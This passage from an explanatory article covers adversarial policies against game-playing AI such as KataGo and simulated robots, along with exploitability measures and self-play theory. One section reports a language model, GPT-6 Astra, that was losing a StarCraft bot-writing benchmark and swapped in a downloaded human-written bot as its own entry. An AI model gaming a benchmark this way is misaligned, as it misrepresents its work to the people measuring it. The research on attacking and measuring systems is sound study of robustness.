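# Robustness of learned decision systems against deceptive or unexpected adversarial tactics

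## Trained decision systems and the opponents they face

A trained decision system is a computer program that chooses actions by a rule it has learned from data or experience, rather than one written by a programmer. Examples include game-playing programs, robot controllers and language-model agents (chatbots that can also run code, browse the web or send messages). Many of these systems work among people or other programs whose goals differ from theirs, such as an opposing player, another driver or the author of a fraudulent email. Robustness here means continuing to perform well whatever such an opponent does. It is separate from skill, because a program that can beat every professional can still lose repeatedly to an opponent who makes moves its training never covered or misleads it about the state of play.

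### How a Go program learns to choose moves

In Go, for example, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, each trying to surround territory and capture the other's stones. KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program when Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) studied it in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, which explains how KataGo works.

A system's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action from what it observes. KataGo observes the board and the recent moves. Its policy comes from a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings called weights. One output of the network, the policy head, gives each possible next move a probability. Another, the value head, estimates the chance of winning from the current position.

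Reward is a number that scores how well the system did. For a Go program, the simplest scheme gives 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and nothing before the game ends. Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights by trial and error so that the policy collects more reward. Formally, it looks for the policy π that maximises E[Σ rₜ], where rₜ is the reward at step t and E is the average over everything that chance and the other player might do. Nobody has to tell the program which moves were good, but it may play hundreds of moves before it receives any reward.

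KataGo learns through self-play, in which the current network chooses moves for both sides with the help of a look-ahead search. Training then adjusts the value head to predict who won the game and the policy head to imitate the search's choices. Because the search usually finds better moves than the policy head does alone, imitating it strengthens the policy, which in turn improves the next round of searching. The latest KataGo networks at the time of the study had trained for the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on a single V100, an Nvidia data-centre chip.

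Monte Carlo tree search grows a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. It starts from the current position and follows moves it has already examined, favouring those that the policy head rates highly and those whose follow-ups have looked good so far, until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. The network evaluates that position, and the result updates the estimate for every move on the path leading to it. Visits are the number of positions examined before each move, so more visits mean more looking ahead. Wang and colleagues estimated that, without search, the strongest KataGo network plays like one of the top 100 European players. At 4,096 visits, it is already much stronger than the best humans.

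Looking ahead also requires predicting the opponent's replies, which KataGo does with its own network. These predictions are good in self-play because the opponent is a copy of KataGo, but against an unfamiliar opponent they rest on the assumption that it will play as KataGo would.

### Average-case and worst-case performance

Reinforcement learning raises a policy's average performance over the situations that arise in training. Let V(π, o) be the probability that policy π beats opponent o. Average-case performance is the mean of V(π, o) over a population of opponents, weighted by how often each one appears. Worst-case performance is the minimum of V(π, o) over whichever set of opponents we choose to allow.

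A program's average win rate can be much higher than its win rate against its worst opponent. Suppose a program faces 1,000 kinds of opponent equally often, wins 99 per cent of its games against 999 of them and loses every game to the last. Its average win rate is 98.9 per cent and its worst-case win rate is zero. Fixing the weakness completely would raise the average by only a tenth of a percentage point, so training to maximise the average puts little pressure on the program to fix it. If the last kind of opponent never appears in training, the weakness doesn't affect the training results and there is no pressure to fix it.

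A learned system's average performance is a fair guide to its future results when situations arise more or less at random, as when strangers log on to a Go server for a friendly game. An adversary, meaning an opponent who is trying to make the system fail, chooses the situations deliberately. An adversary who finds the one strategy in a thousand that beats the system can play it every time, which makes the system's record against everyone else irrelevant.

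Self-play offers some protection against exploitation, because each copy of the program gains by finding flaws in the other. Wang and colleagues point out that self-play tends to find the easy exploits and make the program immune to them, and that idealised versions provably converge to an equilibrium strategy, which no opponent can beat on average. Real training is far from this ideal. Go has roughly 10¹⁷² possible states, and two copies of one program mostly visit the small part of them that their shared style of play leads to, so they get little practice in positions that arise only after a move both rate as bad. The same researchers trained an opponent that won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although amateurs could beat that opponent.

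Perfect play in Go is computationally infeasible, so no one can expect a Go program to have no weaknesses. Researchers can still study how large the weaknesses are, which is formally measured by exploitability, and how hard they are to find. Both depend on which opponents are considered, since KataGo would lose to a perfect player and also to an attacker who could rewrite its code.

### Stating the threat: actions, access and goal

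Security researchers use a threat model to define which opponents they are considering. It states what the adversary may do, what it may see of the system under attack (the victim), and what it is trying to achieve. A claim that a system is robust or has been broken means little without a threat model.

An opponent's permitted actions determine what kind of failure is being studied. In the Go experiments, the adversary could place a stone or pass, like any other player. Someone facing a delivery robot can walk, stop or stand in its way, and someone facing a language-model agent can usually write to it.

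Access comes in three conventional grades.

| Access | What the adversary can do | With a Go program |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | See the victim's actions and nothing of its workings | Play it on a website |
| Gray-box | Also run the victim on any input and read the network's outputs, but not its weights | Run a copy at home and feed it invented positions |
| White-box | Also read the weights | Open the network file and calculate how each weight affects the choice of move |

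Wang and colleagues limited themselves to gray-box access, even though KataGo's networks are free to download. They could not, for instance, start their adversary's network from a copy of KataGo's weights. The restriction makes their result more general, because anyone who can run a copy of a commercial program has the same access, even if the vendor does not publish the weights. In some experiments they also tested the finished adversary on programs it had never trained against, which they describe as an extreme case of a black-box attack.

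An adversary's goal in Go is simple because the game is zero-sum, so making the victim fail is the same as winning. In other settings, the two can differ. For example, a driver who provokes a self-driving car into a collision has made the car fail but gained nothing by the ordinary standards of driving. An adversary may also want one specific mistake, such as a payment to the wrong account, and not care how well the system does otherwise.

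The Go study also kept KataGo's policy fixed, so the program could not learn from its defeats. This matches the common practice of training a model once and deploying it unchanged. The researchers also counted the adversary's computing time, because someone who trained a better Go program for longer than KataGo's developers had would also win, but would show only that stronger players beat weaker ones.

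### Tactics, tampering and cheating

Here, a tactic is a course of ordinary legal actions within the environment that the adversary and the victim share. Four other ways of making a trained system fail produce similar headlines, but they require different capabilities from the adversary and call for different remedies.

An attacker can alter a system's input so that it acts on something that did not happen, for example by editing the camera image that reaches a robot. Wang and colleagues discuss a Go version of this attack by Lan and colleagues, who added two carefully chosen moves to a board and made KataGo play poorly when it searched with fewer than 50 visits. The added moves barely changed KataGo's estimated winning chances at 800 visits, so they had not ruined the position. Wang and colleagues object that the altered history includes a seemingly poor move by KataGo that it never chose,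 and that an attacker who could dictate an opponent's moves could more easily make it resign. The experiment reveals something about how fragile the network's judgement is, but a player in a real game could not carry out this attack.

Poisoning happens while the system is still learning. For example, a Go program might learn partly from games in a public archive. A saboteur could upload thousands of games in which a particular blunder is followed by a recorded win, and the program would learn to make that blunder. Its eventual opponent would not need to do anything clever.

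An adversary can also remove the victim's options. Kujur (2026), in *When Actions Disappear*, trained an adversary to delete some of a player's legal actions before the player chooses. In an enlarged version of Leduc poker, a small research game, a learning program lost an average of 0.09 per hand with its full set of actions, 0.63 when actions were deleted at random and 3.00 when the trained adversary chose the deletions. The harm evidently depends a great deal on which actions disappear and when. In a second game, a prey crosses a grid towards a goal while a predator tries to intercept it. Permanently removing the "up" move did almost no harm because the prey found another route, but removing whichever move mattered most at each square lowered the average score from +0.70 to −0.58.

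Many legal tactics also limit an opponent's choices. A check in chess leaves few replies, and a parked lorry closes a lane. The difference is the source of the restriction. The rules of chess limit the replies to a check, but no bet in poker takes away the other player's right to raise. Kujur therefore gives the adversary control of the environment itself, as the operator of a platform or simulator might have.

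An opponent can break the rules of a contest, as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did in a StarCraft tournament on 2 October 2026. StarCraft: Brood War is a 1998 strategy game in which players gather resources, build armies and destroy each other's bases. The tournament, StarSkirmish, is run by Kai McPheeters and has language models write the programs, or bots, that play the game. Astra was competing against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Pluto, a bot written by a human, and was struggling. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft And Decides To Cheat* (Kotzer, 2026) reports that Astra then downloaded Stardust, one of the best bots in existence, written by Bruce Mackenzie Nielsen in 2020, and entered it in place of its own. McPheeters restored Astra's earlier code and let it continue. *GPT-6 Astra no duda en hacer trampas* (Europa Press, 2026) reports that Astra then defeated other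 high-level bots, leaving only Pluto to beat.

Every command that Stardust gives during a match is legal in StarCraft, so the case for calling this cheating rests on the rules and purpose of the competition. *StarSkirmish Bench* (McPheeters, 2026) describes a benchmark in which each model has one hour to write a bot, and the score is supposed to measure how strong a bot it can write. The description doesn't explicitly ban copying, but *GPT-6 Astra Tried to Replace Its StarCraft Bot With a Human-Written Rival* (Kicevski, 2026) notes that the task was to build a bot rather than import a finished one. A score earned by Stardust would have measured Nielsen's work.

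The next version of the benchmark, dated 15 October, shows how much Astra stood to gain from the swap. In *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2*, McPheeters (2026) cut off the models' internet access, without presenting the change as a response to the incident, and Astra's own bots won 7 per cent of their games against Stardust and two other leading human-written bots. The episode is good evidence of how a language model may behave when it is losing, but it provides almost no evidence about the robustness of the model's opponents. If the copy of Stardust had beaten Pluto, the win would only have confirmed that Stardust is a strong bot, which was already well known.

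### Unexpected tactics and deceptive ones

A legal tactic can be unexpected without being deceptive, though people often confuse the two. A tactic is unexpected if the system's training included little or nothing like it, whether or not the opponent is hiding anything. For example, a beginner who fills the edge of a Go board with apparently pointless stones conceals no plan but may produce positions that self-play never reached.

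Deception is behaviour chosen to make the system infer something false and act on it. The standard example is a poker bluff, in which a player bets heavily with a weak hand so that the opponent will infer a strong one and fold. Bluffs need not be unexpected. A poker program trained by self-play will have encountered many of them, but they still work some of the time because large bets often do indicate strong hands, and the program would do worse if it ignored them.

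A tactic can be both deceptive and unexpected. A poker player might bluff with a sequence of bets that never occurred in a program's training, and the program might treat the sequence as a sign of a strong hand because it resembles the way strong hands are usually played. More training would make the sequence familiar, but the player's cards would still be hidden.

Attacks in Go are harder to classify as deceptive, because both players see the whole board. Wang and colleagues write that their adversary "tricks" KataGo and "lures" it into losing a large group of stones, and KataGo did misjudge positions that were in full view. But they trained the adversary only to win, and did not reward it for causing misjudgements as such. Its moves were certainly unexpected, but whether they were also deceptive depends on whether training a system to win, when it wins through its opponent's mistake, amounts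 to choosing that mistake.

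## Exploitability: how much the best possible opponent could win

Exploitability measures how much a policy could lose to the opponent best suited to beating it. Its definition uses two ideas from game theory, the best response and the equilibrium strategy.

A best response to a policy is the strategy that wins the most against it on average. The definition assumes an opponent who knows the policy completely, including how often it bluffs with each hand, but who cannot see its hidden cards or predict its next random choice.

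In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees its player at least a fixed average result, called the value of the game, against every opponent. The value is zero in a game that treats both players alike, such as rock-paper-scissors or a pair of Go games with the colours swapped. Some games favour one side. For Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, where players cannot see each other's marks, *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) reports a value of about 0.67 for the player who moves first.

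Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, give the standard formula. For a policy π,

expl(π) = maxₒ u(o, π) − v,

where u(o, π) is what opponent o wins on average against π, and v is the value of the game to the opponent. The maximum is what a best response wins, so exploitability is the part of those winnings that comes from π's mistakes rather than from the rules. It is zero for an equilibrium strategy and positive for any other. Programs usually have to play both seats, so Rudolph and colleagues average the best response's winnings over the two, which makes the values cancel.

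Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player chooses rock half the time, paper a quarter of the time, and scissors a quarter of the time, and the loser of each round pays the winner 1.

| Opponent always plays | Result from rock (½) | Result from paper (¼) | Result from scissors (¼) | Opponent's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −0.25 | +0.25 | 0 |
| Paper | +0.50 | 0 | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| Scissors | −0.50 | +0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |

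An opponent who mixes moves gets a weighted average of these three results, so no strategy does better than always playing paper, and the player's exploitability is 0.25 per round. If the player chose each move a third of the time, every row would be zero, which makes that the equilibrium strategy.

Constant paper is a best response to the rock-heavy player but a terrible strategy in general, because constant scissors would win 1 from it every round. The equilibrium player wins nothing on average from the rock-heavy player because it does not adjust to its opponent's habits. Low exploitability limits losses but does not ensure large wins against weak opponents.

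### Exact calculation in small games

A computer can find a best response exactly by working backwards from the end of the game to the opening move, using the values of later decisions to evaluate earlier ones. At each of the opponent's decisions, it uses the policy's known probabilities to work out how likely each hidden hand is, given the moves so far, and picks the action with the best average result. It has to cover every situation that could arise, so the amount of computation grows with the size of the game.

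Leduc hold'em, a common test game, has only 936 information states, which are distinct situations as a player sees them. Rudolph and colleagues wrote code for five games with between 6 and 27 million information states each. The code takes roughly 30 to 90 seconds to evaluate a policy. They argue that tiny games test the wrong skill. A program can do well in Leduc by learning near-perfect play for a few situations it meets repeatedly, whereas a large game requires sound play in a vast number of situations it has never visited.

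Researchers can still calculate exploitability exactly for two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes, which has about 10¹⁴ decision points. In the no-limit version, players can bet any number of their chips, which raises the count to more than 10¹⁶⁰, according to *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016). Exact calculation is infeasible for a game that large, as it is for Go.

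### Lower bounds from searched and trained opponents

In larger games, researchers build the most damaging opponent they can and measure its winnings. No legal opponent can win more on average than a best response, so, apart from sampling error, these winnings are a lower bound on exploitability. For example, if a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and an opponent wins 97 per cent of its games against a Go program while playing each colour equally often, the program's exploitability is at least 0.94 out of a possible 1. A low figure is much harder to interpret, because the opponent may have been bad at finding weaknesses.

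Local best response, Lisý and Bowling's method for poker, needs no training. At the start of a hand, it treats every pair of cards the victim could hold as equally likely. After each of the victim's actions, it updates these probabilities using Bayes' rule. It multiplies the probability of each pair by the probability that the victim would have acted that way with it, then rescales the results to sum to one. The updated probabilities are exact because the method can query the victim's policy for every possible pair.

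Local best response then looks one action ahead, on the simplifying assumption that nobody will bet again afterwards. It estimates the gain from a bet of size a as

f × P + (1 − f) × (w × (P + a) − (1 − w) × (c + a)),

where P is the pot, c is the number of chips needed to match the victim's last bet, f is the probability that the victim folds, and w is the probability of winning if it does not. With 100 chips in the pot and nothing to match, a bet of 100 that makes the victim fold 40 per cent of the time, and wins 45 per cent of the remaining hands, is worth 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × (0.45 × 200 − 0.55 × 100) = 61 chips. The method compares this figure with those for calling and for other bet sizes, takes the largest, and folds if none is above zero.

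Lisý and Bowling tested local best response on four entrants to the Annual Computer Poker Competition: two University of Alberta bots, from 2013 and 2014, and Slumbot and Act1, which came second and third in 2016. They did not test the 2016 winner because its developers could not support the evaluation before the deadline. Scores are in thousandths of a big blind per hand, where the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open each hand. The top three bots of 2016 were separated by less than 24 in their matches against each other. Local best response, at its most effective settings, won 3,302 from Act1, 4,020 from Slumbot and about 5,000 from each of the Alberta bots. A player who immediately folds every hand loses 750, so each of the four bots would have lost less than a quarter as much to this opponent by folding every hand.

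Much of the bots' weakness came from being built on a simplified game in which similar hands count as the same hand. Their developers solved this smaller game because no-limit poker is too large to solve directly. Local best response distinguishes every hand and profits when the bots fail to tell hands apart.

The bound depends heavily on how researchers set up local best response. When the method could choose among 56 bet sizes from the first betting round, it won only 763 from Slumbot. It won 3,763 when Lisý and Bowling made it check or call through the first two rounds, because it otherwise bet heavily before it had much information about Slumbot's cards. The method can also miss a weakness entirely. Against a bot that distinguished every hand but used only a few bet sizes, it lost 536 per hand when limited to the same sizes, although an exact best response under that limit wins 90. With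 all 56 sizes available in the last two rounds, it won 2,403. The bot had no strategy for the additional sizes and treated them as the nearest ones it had.

In *Approximate Exploitability* (2022), Timbers, Bard and colleagues replaced the poker-specific rules with learning. A victim with a fixed policy can be treated as part of the environment, so finding a best response is an ordinary single-agent reinforcement-learning problem. Their method, approximate best response, trains a network through games against the victim and combines it with a tree search that uses the victim's own policy to predict its replies. In small games where the exact answer was available, the method recovered 95 per cent or more of the possible winnings against nearly all the imperfect equilibrium strategies they tried.

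Against a reconstruction of Slumbot, it won 1,259 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Local best response won less than this when it could bet from the first round, but won far more, 4,020, after hand-tuning. Both figures are lower bounds on exploitability, so the larger one is more informative, even though a cruder method produced it.

Timbers and colleagues also attacked AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned Go, chess and shogi by self-play. They first trained an opponent directly against two versions of AlphaZero that examined 800 positions per move, and it won about 20 per cent of games against one and 40 per cent against the other. They then trained it in stages, starting against a version that did almost no searching and working up to 800 positions per move. Wang and colleagues read the resulting curves as a 90 per cent win rate against AlphaZero without search and 65 per cent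 at 800 positions per move. They estimate that AlphaZero with 800 positions per move plays at least as well as a top-200 professional. The higher win rates came from a better training schedule for the attacker, so the first results had badly understated how exploitable AlphaZero was.

Exploitability also doesn't measure how hard a weakness is to find. In Leduc hold'em, always folding has an exploitability of 1, and a rough approximation to equilibrium play that Timbers and colleagues tested has an exploitability of 1.01. Yet their attacker had more difficulty learning to exploit the second policy, which is far more complex.

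### Why ratings and match records are poor substitutes

A game is non-transitive when A beats B and B beats C, yet C beats A. Rock-paper-scissors is the simplest example. Rating systems such as Elo, which chess and Go players use, give each player one number and predict results from the difference between two players' numbers. In the usual version, a player rated d points above an opponent is expected to average 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) points per game. These ratings cannot represent a cycle, because A would need a higher rating than B, B than C, and C than A.

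A rock-paper-scissors league could have four players: one who always plays rock, one who always plays paper, one who always plays scissors, and one who chooses at random with equal probabilities. Each would break even on average over a full round of matches, so all four would get the same rating. But the first three have an exploitability of 1, the highest possible, while the fourth has an exploitability of zero.

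Real programs also rank differently on head-to-head results and exploitability. Slumbot beat Act1 in the 2016 poker competition, but local best response won more from Slumbot than from Act1. Timbers and colleagues attacked two versions of AlphaZero, one of which won only 23 per cent of the games between them. That version lost less to the trained opponent before the researchers introduced training in stages. These comparisons are only suggestive, because each compares two lower bounds on exploitability and a stronger attacker might reverse the order.

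Rubin (2026), in *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks in Legends of Code and Magic*, found a larger discrepancy. Legends of Code and Magic is a two-player card game designed for AI competitions, in which players cannot see each other's hands or the order of the decks. ByteRL, its 2022 champion, chooses each action from a single evaluation of its network, without searching ahead. Rubin built an agent that compares plans for its whole turn by sampling cards the opponent might hold and estimating how each plan would work out. One version won 50.5 per cent of its games against ByteRL, so the two look equally good.

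Rubin then trained an attacker as a best response to each agent until its win rate levelled off. The attacker reached 90.1 per cent against ByteRL and 61.9 per cent against the search agent, so its margin above an even 50 per cent was more than three times as large against ByteRL.

However, the settings differed. In the 50.5 per cent match, the search agent sampled 64 possible sets of hidden cards and did not know what was in the opponent's deck. Under attack, it sampled 16 and knew the deck's contents. A version that sampled 64 under attack lost 69.3 per cent of its games, which narrowed the gap with ByteRL to a still large 21 points. The search agent may also have been harder for the attacker to learn from, so part of the difference may reflect how easily weaknesses can be found rather than how large they are.

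Researchers still often have only match results to go on in large games. Fan and Farina (2026), in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a no-limit poker agent that beat the 2022 version of Slumbot by 0.033 big blinds per hand over a million hands. This narrow win is weak evidence that the agent has low exploitability, because local best response won 4.02 big blinds per hand against the 2016 version of Slumbot.

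Other ranking methods handle cycles better than Elo. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) used two of them to compare game-playing algorithms across more than 400 environments. Such methods summarize results among the tested players more fairly, but an untested opponent could still beat the top-ranked player.

### The argument that self-play leads to unexploitable play

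In self-play, each copy of the policy gains by exploiting the other's flaws, so in principle the policy should stop changing only when no exploitable flaws remain. Training therefore appears to produce low exploitability without anyone having to measure it.

A mathematical result supports an idealised version of this argument. In fictitious play, introduced in 1951, each new policy is a best response to the average of all earlier policies. To play the average, a player picks one of the earlier policies at random before each game and follows it to the end. In a two-player zero-sum game, the exploitability of the average approaches zero as more policies are added.

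In rock-paper-scissors, fictitious play might begin with constant rock. Paper is the best response to rock, and also to the half-rock, half-paper average that follows. Once paper makes up two thirds of the average, scissors does as well as paper, and soon does better. The average approaches one third of each move. This convergence depends on several assumptions, most of which don't hold in real training.

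**The game has two players with exactly opposed interests.** This holds in Go and two-player poker. With three or more players, an equilibrium strategy does not guarantee a result, because the others can change their play in ways that hurt a player who sticks to it. Drivers do not have exactly opposed interests, since they all want to avoid a crash.

In fictitious play, each new policy is a best response. Training a network to a full best response is an entire reinforcement-learning problem, and fictitious play would require doing this at every step. Ordinary self-play instead adjusts the policy towards whatever did somewhat better in recent games, so it may never correct a weakness that takes a long and unusual sequence of moves to exploit.

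**The opponent is the average of all earlier policies.** In the simplest form of self-play, the opponent is instead the latest copy of the policy. In rock-paper-scissors, best responses to that copy cycle endlessly from rock to paper to scissors. Rudolph and colleagues note that gradual learning methods also tend to cycle, diverge or behave chaotically in such games instead of settling at an equilibrium.

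**Fictitious play's guarantee applies to the average policy, not the most recent one.** In the example above, every individual policy always plays the same move and has an exploitability of 1, even as the average policy's exploitability approaches zero. Developers normally release a single network from late in training rather than the average.

**The policy can represent equilibrium play.** In poker or rock-paper-scissors, this requires choosing actions at random with the right probabilities, but some learning methods can only produce policies that always take the same action in the same situation. Li, Schultz and colleagues observe that the kind of search AlphaZero uses cannot minimise exploitability in games with hidden information, such as poker. Go has no hidden information, so perfect play does not require randomising, but a finite network may still be unable to represent it.

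The convergence result assumes unlimited time and exact calculation. A real program learns only from the games it plays, which may not cover every situation that matters. *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) addresses this problem in long games where useful feedback is rare. Changing where training games start let existing methods reach low exploitability on a fixed computing budget, but it could also bias the equilibrium they learned, so a further correction was needed.

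Breaking these premises removes the guarantee, but self-play can still work well without one. Rudolph and colleagues carried out 7,000 training runs on their five games and measured exploitability exactly. Methods derived from fictitious play and similar theory did no better than general-purpose policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly towards higher reward. The policy-gradient methods they tested also reward the policy for keeping its choices random and limit how far each update can move it. Fan and Farina later reduced the random noise in their estimates of how good each action was, which lowered exploitability by more than 15 per cent compared with tuned versions of such methods. They acknowledge that no general theorem guarantees their method converges when a neural network represents the policy.

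*Beyond Reasoning* (Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues, 2025) measures how much trained opponents won against Solly, a program that learned Liar's Poker through self-play. In this game, each player holds a few hidden digits, and the players take turns making rising claims about how often a digit appears in all the hands combined, until everyone challenges the latest claim. Solly learned a reduced version with three players and three digits each. The researchers froze Solly at various points in its training and trained new opponents to exploit it, each playing against two copies of Solly. The opponents' gain fell from about 1.0 per round against an early version to about 0.25 against later ones, out of a possible 2.

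Self-play therefore made Solly considerably harder to exploit but did not remove its weaknesses. Dewey and colleagues point out that the attacker's remaining gain is a lower bound on what the best possible opponent could win. Some of the drop in the attacker's gain could reflect weaknesses that became harder to find, although an attacker with a larger network won no more than the original.

In the two-player version, Solly won 48 per cent of 100 hands against elite human players, too few hands to distinguish its results from break-even. Against a trained opponent, it won 44 per cent of 1,000 hands, a clear loss of about 0.12 per hand.

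### Whether cycles fade as skill rises

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) argue in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that strong players rarely beat one another in cycles in games people enjoy playing. If so, self-play would need less protection against cycles. They picture a game's strategies arranged by skill from bottom to top, with the width at each level showing how many strategies of similar skill beat one another in cycles. There are few ways to play perfectly or to lose to everyone, so the shape is narrow at both ends and very wide in the middle.

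"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that games can contain enormous cycles among strategies of middling skill, where each strategy beats the next and the last beats the first. Two Go players could use their early moves to identify themselves, then decide who will lose by consulting a fixed list of which identity beats which. The list can contain any pattern, including one giant cycle. Go players can send at least 1,000 bits of information this way, so the game contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. Nobody trying to win would play like this, and the proof does not show how often cycles occur among strong players.

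Czarnecki and colleagues generated about 1,000 players for each game by varying how far standard search programs looked ahead and changing their random choices. Some of the players tried to lose. The researchers played them all against one another, calculated an equilibrium mixture over the whole group, and set aside the players in that mixture as the top cluster. They then repeated the process with the remaining players. The largest clusters appeared at middling skill in the real games they examined, including Go on a 3×3 board. *JiangJun* (2023) reports a similar shape in more than 10,000 records of people playing Xiangqi, or Chinese chess.

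If this account is right, a learner that is already strong needs fewer different training partners to keep improving. Czarnecki and colleagues show that a single policy playing itself is guaranteed to keep improving only in a fully transitive game, and that in other games it may need opponents varied and numerous enough to cover the cycles at its level.

Wang and colleagues answer that they found substantial non-transitivity near the top of Go. Their adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and most amateurs beat the adversary. This contradicts the strictest version of Czarnecki and colleagues' spinning top, in which every strategy at one level beats every strategy below it, because KataGo and the amateurs would then have to share a level. A looser version in the same paper requires only that each cluster as a whole does at least as well as those below it, so a weak strategy can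 still beat a particular strong one.

The experiments were also unlikely to reveal such a strategy, because standard search programs and human players, unlike an adversary trained against KataGo, choose moves that should work against opponents in general. Czarnecki and colleagues' evidence supports the claim that ordinary players form fewer cycles as they improve, but it provides little reassurance about an opponent built to beat one program. Superhuman programs may also be well short of the perfect play at which the spinning top narrows to a point.

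## Adversarial policies: training an opponent against one fixed system

An adversarial policy is trained to beat one particular victim through ordinary legal actions. The training resembles self-play, except that the victim's policy stays fixed and only the adversary learns. Training the adversary is therefore a single-agent reinforcement-learning problem, like finding a best response.

*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) formalizes this. In a two-player game, the next state depends on the current state s, the adversary's action a and the victim's action b. If b comes from a fixed policy, the probability of each next state depends only on s and a. The rules of the game don't determine how the victim will respond, so even an adversary with a perfect model of the rules has to learn by playing.

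An adversary may beat the victim by exploiting a weakness or simply by playing better. To distinguish the two, Wang and colleagues look for non-transitivity: the adversary beats the victim, the victim beats a third player, and the third player beats the adversary. A generally stronger adversary would normally beat the third player too. If the adversary loses to that player, its success against the victim must depend on something particular to the victim.

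Their strongest Go adversary, which beats KataGo, fits this pattern. One of the researchers, a Go novice, beat the adversary by 36.5 points playing black and by 65.5 playing white. Over a month of public play on the KGS Go server, it played more than 2,300 games and ranked around 17 kyu, a novice's level. One flaw in the comparison is that the adversary, which chooses its moves by predicting the other player's replies, predicted that people would reply as KataGo does. Wang and colleagues doubt that better predictions would have helped much, because the adversary also did poorly against some other versions of KataGo.

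### Robots that lose to an opponent on the ground

Gleave and colleagues introduced the method in games between simulated robots. As victims, they used policies that Bansal and colleagues at OpenAI had already trained and released. Each robot senses the position, speed and contact forces of its own joints, and the position of its opponent's joints. An opponent can therefore change part of what the victim observes just by moving.

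Three of the games use humanoid robots. In You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. Kick and Defend is a penalty shoot-out between a kicker and a goalie. In Sumo Humans, two robots share a round arena, and one wins by staying on its feet after the other falls. The victims were the runner, the kicker and one of the sumo wrestlers.

The victims had trained for 680 million to 1,360 million time steps. They played against randomly chosen old versions of their opponents, which gives some protection against cycling. The adversaries trained for 20 million steps, less than 3 per cent of the least-trained victim's total. They used a standard learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization, and a reward that was positive for a win and negative for a loss or a tie.

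Gleave and colleagues compared each adversary with the best ordinary opponent trained by self-play. These results are for the median victim in each game, as measured by the adversary's advantage over the ordinary opponent.

| Game | Ordinary opponent's win rate | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | 47% | 86% |
| Kick and Defend | 80% | 93% |
| Sumo Humans | 71% | 63% |

In the first two games, the adversary drops to the ground and stays there in a contorted position. It never touches the victim, which fails by itself. MIT Technology Review described victims crumpling into a heap or wriggling in circles. A competent runner could go past a blocker that is lying down, so the adversary's high win rate in You Shall Not Pass is hard to explain as good blocking.

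In Sumo Humans, a wrestler that falls over loses, so the adversary could not win by lying down. It learned to kneel in a stable position in the middle of the arena. One victim fell over in 88 per cent of games while trying to tackle it, but the adversary won only 62 and 45 per cent of games against the other two victims, less than ordinary opponents did. Bansal and colleagues had counted a game as a tie if a robot fell before its opponent touched it, but Gleave and colleagues gave the opponent a win. The victims were therefore playing under a slightly different rule from the one they had trained with, which makes this the weakest of the three results.

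### Why the victims fail

Most victims coped well with unfamiliar behaviour and failed only against an opponent trained specifically to defeat them. To test whether the victims lost simply because they had never seen an opponent lying on the ground, Gleave and colleagues matched them against two other strange opponents, one that moved at random and one that went limp. Each won less than 1 per cent of games in You Shall Not Pass and the sumo games. In Kick and Defend, where a goalie can win without doing anything if the kicker misses, they won 30 to 50 per cent, compared with the adversary's 93 per cent.

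A second experiment tested whether the victims were reacting to the sight of the adversary. The researchers replaced the opponent's position in the victim's input with a constant value taken from a typical start of the game. This "masked" victim used the same network but could not see what its opponent was doing. The table gives the blocker's win rate in You Shall Not Pass.

| Blocker | Against the normal runner | Against the masked runner |
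|---|---|---|
| Ordinary opponent | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | 1% |

Hiding the opponent from the runner made the runner much worse against an ordinary blocker but almost unbeatable against the adversary. The adversary must have been winning by affecting what the runner observed, because physical obstruction would have worked just as well against a runner that couldn't see its opponent. Gleave and colleagues point out that an ideal reasoner would never do worse with more information, because it could ignore what it didn't need.

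The same table shows that the adversary beats the normal runner but loses to the masked runner, which an ordinary blocker beats easily. The adversary is therefore not a generally good blocker. The cycle is less clear than the one in Go because the players have different roles and the normal runner beats the ordinary blocker only slightly more than half the time.

The researchers also examined the victims' activations, the numbers a network computes between its input and its output. They recorded 20,000 time steps of a victim playing against each opponent and fitted a Gaussian mixture model to the activations from games against one ordinary opponent. The model describes these activations as 20 overlapping bell-shaped clusters and gives a likelihood for any new data point. The adversary produced the least likely activations. Other ordinary opponents produced activations nearly as likely as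 fresh data from the original opponent, except in Sumo Humans.

This analysis confirms that the adversary pushes the victim's network into an unusual state, but it does not fully explain why the victim loses. The randomly moving opponent induced activations only slightly more likely than those the adversary induced, yet it hardly ever won in two of the three games. Unusual activations may be a useful warning sign, but something more specific about the adversary's posture must be causing the falls.

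Gleave and colleagues suspected that an adversary does better when it controls more of the victim's input. They compared Sumo Humans, where 24 of the victim's inputs describe the opponent's joints, with the same game between four-legged "ant" robots, where 15 do. The adversary won much less often against the ants. This fits their hypothesis, but a four-legged body is also harder to topple, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of inputs.

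During self-play, the victims had many chances to discover that a blocker could win by lying down, since a blocker that learned this would have earned more reward. They may have missed it because self-play can settle on a pair of policies where no small change helps either one, even though a very different strategy would easily beat one of them. Gleave and colleagues started their adversary from random behaviour, which gave it a chance of reaching strategies far from those the victim had practised against.

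### Retraining the victim

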